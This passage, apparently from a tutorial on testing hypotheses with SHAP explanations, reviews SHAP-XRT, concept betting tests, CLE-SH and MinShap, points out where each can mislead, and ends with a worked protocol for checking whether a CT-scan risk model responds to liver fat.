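The last experiment is the most convincing, because Cinà and colleagues knew that one of the models had a fault. They used SQuAD, a data set of questions with short passages that contain the answers. Ko and colleagues had shown in 2020 that a model trained only on passages with the answer in one position learns to pick answers from that position. Cinà and colleagues trained one language model on passages whose first sentence always contained the answer, and another on about as many passages with the answers spread evenly over the sentences. The first model did much worse than the second on ordinary passages.

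The researchers calculated what share of the SHAP attribution within the passage fell on its first sentence. The share was usually around half or more for the biased model. For the unbiased model, it was most often between 10% and 20%, and it rose when the first sentence contained the answer. The SHAP values thus revealed a fault they had built in. About 10% of the test cases are missing from this comparison because an error in the SHAP library stopped the calculation.

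A histogram of the shares already shows the difference between the models, and the extra scores are harder to interpret. The biased model's AUC dipped at a cut-off of 50%, and the unbiased model's was low at 10%. Each model's shares cluster around these respective values, so many cases on both sides of the cut-off had nearly identical explanations. A low AUC here reflects where the analyst put the cut-off and doesn't mean that the hypothesis is false.

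Explanation methods can also add their own bias towards some positions. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) separates this bias from the model's by comparing several methods on the same trained model. The methods show different biases, so the model cannot be the only source. Cinà and colleagues reduce this problem by applying the same method to both models, because any bias from SHAP itself would probably raise both shares. A researcher with only one model could not make this comparison.

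Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that all four experiments assume the SHAP values are faithful to the model. The impossibility theorem is a reason to doubt this assumption for hypotheses about which way a feature moves the output. Cinà and colleagues also warn that results can change with the exact wording of the hypothesis, and recommend testing several versions. Reporting every version is therefore important, because a researcher who tries enough cut-offs will probably find one that gives the expected answer.

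### What other tests try to reject

A statistical test rejects a claim, called the null hypothesis, if the data would be too unlikely were the claim true. Several tests related to SHAP report significance, but their null hypotheses differ. *SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) tests the effect of a feature on one prediction, while Teneggi and Sulam test concepts. *CLE-SH* (Kim, Lee and Seo, 2024) applies standard tests to the SHAP values themselves, and *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) tests whether a feature is redundant. The φ-table, described earlier, also contains p-values.

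| Test | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| SHAP-XRT | For this input, adding feature $j$ to the known features in coalition $C$ leaves the distribution of the model's output unchanged |
| Concept test, global | Over the population, the output is independent of how much of the concept the input contains |
| Concept test, global conditional | The same, once the amounts of all the other concepts are known |
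| Concept test, local conditional | For this input, adding the concept to a set of known concepts leaves the distribution of the output unchanged |
| MinShap | The feature adds no information about the outcome once all the other features are known |
| CLE-SH | The SHAP values in a group of cases have a mean of zero, or two groups have the same mean |
| φ-table | The feature's coefficient is zero in a linear model fitted to the original model's output |

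### SHAP-XRT

To run SHAP-XRT, the analyst fixes feature $j$ and the features in $C$ at the input's values, draws the rest from their conditional distribution, and records a statistic such as the average output. The analyst then does this $K$ more times with only the features in $C$ fixed. The p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of repeats with a statistic at least as large}}{K+1}.$$

A small p-value means that knowing feature $j$ raised the output more than chance would explain. The analyst can test for a decrease by reversing the output and running the test again.

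Each coalition in this test corresponds to one marginal contribution, $\gamma$, in the Shapley formula. For a model whose output lies between 0 and 1, Teneggi and colleagues prove that the expected p-value is at most about $1-\gamma$ when $K$ is large. At the usual 5% level, a contribution above 0.95 is therefore enough to expect a rejection. If the contribution is below about −0.22, the test for an increase should not reject. Between these values, the contribution alone isn't enough to predict whether the test will reject.

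The SHAP value itself relates to a broader null hypothesis, that feature $j$ has no effect with any coalition. The expected p-value for this hypothesis is at most about $2(1-\phi_j)$, so a SHAP value must be at least 0.975 to guarantee an expected p-value of 0.05 or less. Few SHAP values are that large, since 0.975 is almost the whole range of a probability.

One of their examples shows that this guarantee can fail to detect a feature that matters. A network labels a blood sample as infected if the image contains at least one parasite, and the analyst divides the image into four quarters. When only one quarter contains a parasite, its SHAP value is about 1 and all eight of its tests reject. When two quarters contain one, each gets a SHAP value of about 0.5, because either parasite alone is enough for the label. The bound for each of these quarters is $2(1-0.5)=1$, which gives no evidence,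 although four of its eight tests reject. An analyst who wants to know whether a feature matters should therefore run the tests instead of inferring significance from the size of the SHAP value.

Teneggi and colleagues also take a large negative SHAP value to mean that the feature doesn't contribute to the output. This is a mistake, because such a feature greatly lowers the output. The test fails to reject the null hypothesis only because it is designed to detect increases.

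### Betting on concepts

Teneggi and Sulam apply similar ideas to concepts the user chooses, such as "stripes" or "tail". They use a model that turns images and words into lists of numbers, and treat the similarity between an image and a word as the amount of that concept in the image. If this similarity is a poor measure of stripes, the test is not really about stripes.

Their tests work like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes part of it on each new observation. If the null hypothesis is true, the wealth doesn't grow on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the test rejects the hypothesis once the wealth reaches 20. Concepts whose tests reject sooner rank as more important, and a test can stop early when the evidence is strong.

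To check the method, they created images of coloured digits and trained a network to count them with over 99% accuracy. They set up the data so that the number of red threes depended on the numbers of orange threes and green fives but not on purple sevens. The tests correctly showed no link between the predicted number of red threes and the purple sevens. The tests also correctly showed that green fives mattered only in images with orange threes. But with only 100 observations, one of the tests ranked an irrelevant digit above the green fives.

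Grad-CAM heat maps for the same predictions highlighted only the red threes. Teneggi and Sulam consider this a weakness of heat maps, because a user wouldn't learn that the prediction depends on green fives. But a network that counted only red threes would get the same test results, since images with more green fives tend to contain a different number of red threes. The heat map may therefore correctly show what the network uses, while the test correctly shows what predicts its output. Marginal and conditional SHAP differ in the same way.

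On photographs of animals, the tests were used to pick out the concepts that belong to each species from a list of twenty, half of which did. The global test scored 0.65 and the version that accounts for other concepts scored 0.57, where random picks would score 0.5. Both did better than an older method based on a linear model, which scored 0.53, but a user who relied on them would still get many concepts wrong.

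### Significance tests on SHAP values

CLE-SH is a software package for biomedical researchers. Its developers reviewed 33 papers that used SHAP. Of those that plotted only some features, 15% used a selection method to decide how many to show. The package uses standard tests to decide which features to report and whether a group of patients has mostly positive or mostly negative SHAP values.

A feature's SHAP values can differ significantly from zero even when the feature barely affects the predictions. Suppose a linear model has learned a tiny coefficient for a column of normally distributed random numbers. Everyone above the column's average then gets a SHAP value with the same sign. For 100 such people, a t-test would give a statistic of about 13, far beyond any usual threshold, however small the coefficient is. The test correctly rejects a mean of zero for these SHAP values, but the column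 has no relation to the outcome and almost no effect on the predictions. A significant p-value therefore can't replace measuring the size of the effect or checking the model's accuracy without the feature.

A large p-value in the φ-table by Kim and colleagues doesn't show that the model ignores a feature. The null hypothesis can be true even for a feature that matters a lot, such as temperature in the earlier risk score, where both extremes raised the risk.

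### Testing for redundancy

Zheng and Raskutti replace the average in Shapley's formula with the minimum. In their example, $X_1$ influences $X_2$, which influences $X_3$, which influences the outcome. Each step adds independent noise with a variance of 1. If the value of a coalition is the variance in the outcome that it explains, $X_1$ adds 1 when nothing else is known, but nothing once $X_2$ or $X_3$ is known.

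| Feature | Shapley value | Smallest contribution |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.33 | 0 |
| $X_2$ | 0.83 | 0 |
| $X_3$ | 1.83 | 1 |

All three Shapley values are positive, although someone who knows $X_3$ can ignore the other two. The minimum identifies this correctly.

The minimum works only if a feature that adds nothing to some coalition also adds nothing once all the other features are known. Suppressors break this condition. In the diabetes example, the size of a patient's breakfast doesn't help predict diabetes by itself, so its smallest contribution is zero, but it is very useful once the glucose reading is known. MinShap would wrongly classify it as redundant. Zheng and Raskutti exclude such cases by assuming that the outcome doesn't cause any of the features. They describe this assumption as standard in machine learning, but it fits medical diagnosis poorly, because diseases cause the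 symptoms and test results that a model uses.

### A worked protocol

We can combine these ideas to test the clinician's belief about fatty liver. Suppose a hospital has a model that estimates the risk of a metabolic disorder from CT scans, on which a fatty liver looks darker than a healthy one. The hypothesis is that the model gives a higher risk when the liver contains more fat. The alternative hypotheses are that it responds to liver size, fat elsewhere in the body or the type of scanner.

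1. **Define the explanation.** The analysts divide each scan into eight regions, such as the liver, the spleen and the fat under the skin, and treat each region as one feature. To make a region absent, they adjust its brightness to the average for that region in a background sample. Eight regions form only 256 coalitions, so they can compute the SHAP values without sampling error from the coalitions.
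2. **Write down A and B.** Condition A is that radiologists who haven't seen the model's output diagnose a fatty liver. Condition B is that the liver has the largest positive SHAP value of the eight regions. A random ranking would satisfy B at most one time in eight, which gives a baseline without a cut-off to tune.
3. **State what would refute the hypothesis.** The analysts decide in advance that it fails if the validity is below 75%. It also fails if the liver's SHAP value separates fatty from healthy livers with an AUC below 0.8. This AUC isn't circular, because the labels come from the radiologists and not from the attributions.
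4. **Test the procedure on known cases.** The analysts train one model on scans whose labels depend only on the liver's brightness, and another on scans whose labels depend on a small mark in the corner. The hypothesis should pass for the first model and fail for the second. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) recommends this kind of check, in which researchers alter real data so that they know which features carry the information.
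5. **Use new scans for the real test.** The analysts settle all the details on one set of scans and calculate the results once on another. If 164 of 200 patients with fatty livers satisfy B, the validity is 82%, with a 95% interval of about 77% to 87%. They also report every other hypothesis they tried. With 20 independent tests of true null hypotheses at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false rejection is 64%.
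6. **Change the input.** The analysts brighten the fatty livers to a healthy level, leave the rest of each scan alone and run the model again. The hypothesis predicts a lower risk, and it fails if the risk drops in fewer than 75% of the scans. As a control, they make an equally large change to the spleen. They also enlarge or shrink some livers without changing their brightness, to test the rival hypothesis about size. A radiologist checks that the altered scans still look realistic.

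The results of the SHAP test and the changed scans can disagree:

| SHAP test | Risk after brightening the liver | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Drops | The evidence supports the hypothesis, unless the control changes have the same effect |
| Passes | Doesn't drop | The hypothesis fails, and the liver's credit comes from its effect when other regions are absent |
| Fails | Drops | The model responds to liver fat, but other regions may matter more |
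| Fails | Doesn't drop | The hypothesis fails |

The second row is possible for the same reason that fever had a SHAP value of +1 in the sickness score even though removing it would have raised the score. The changed scans are therefore the stronger evidence about how liver fat affects the prediction. The SHAP test adds a comparison of the liver with the other seven regions and can suggest which region to change next if the hypothesis fails.
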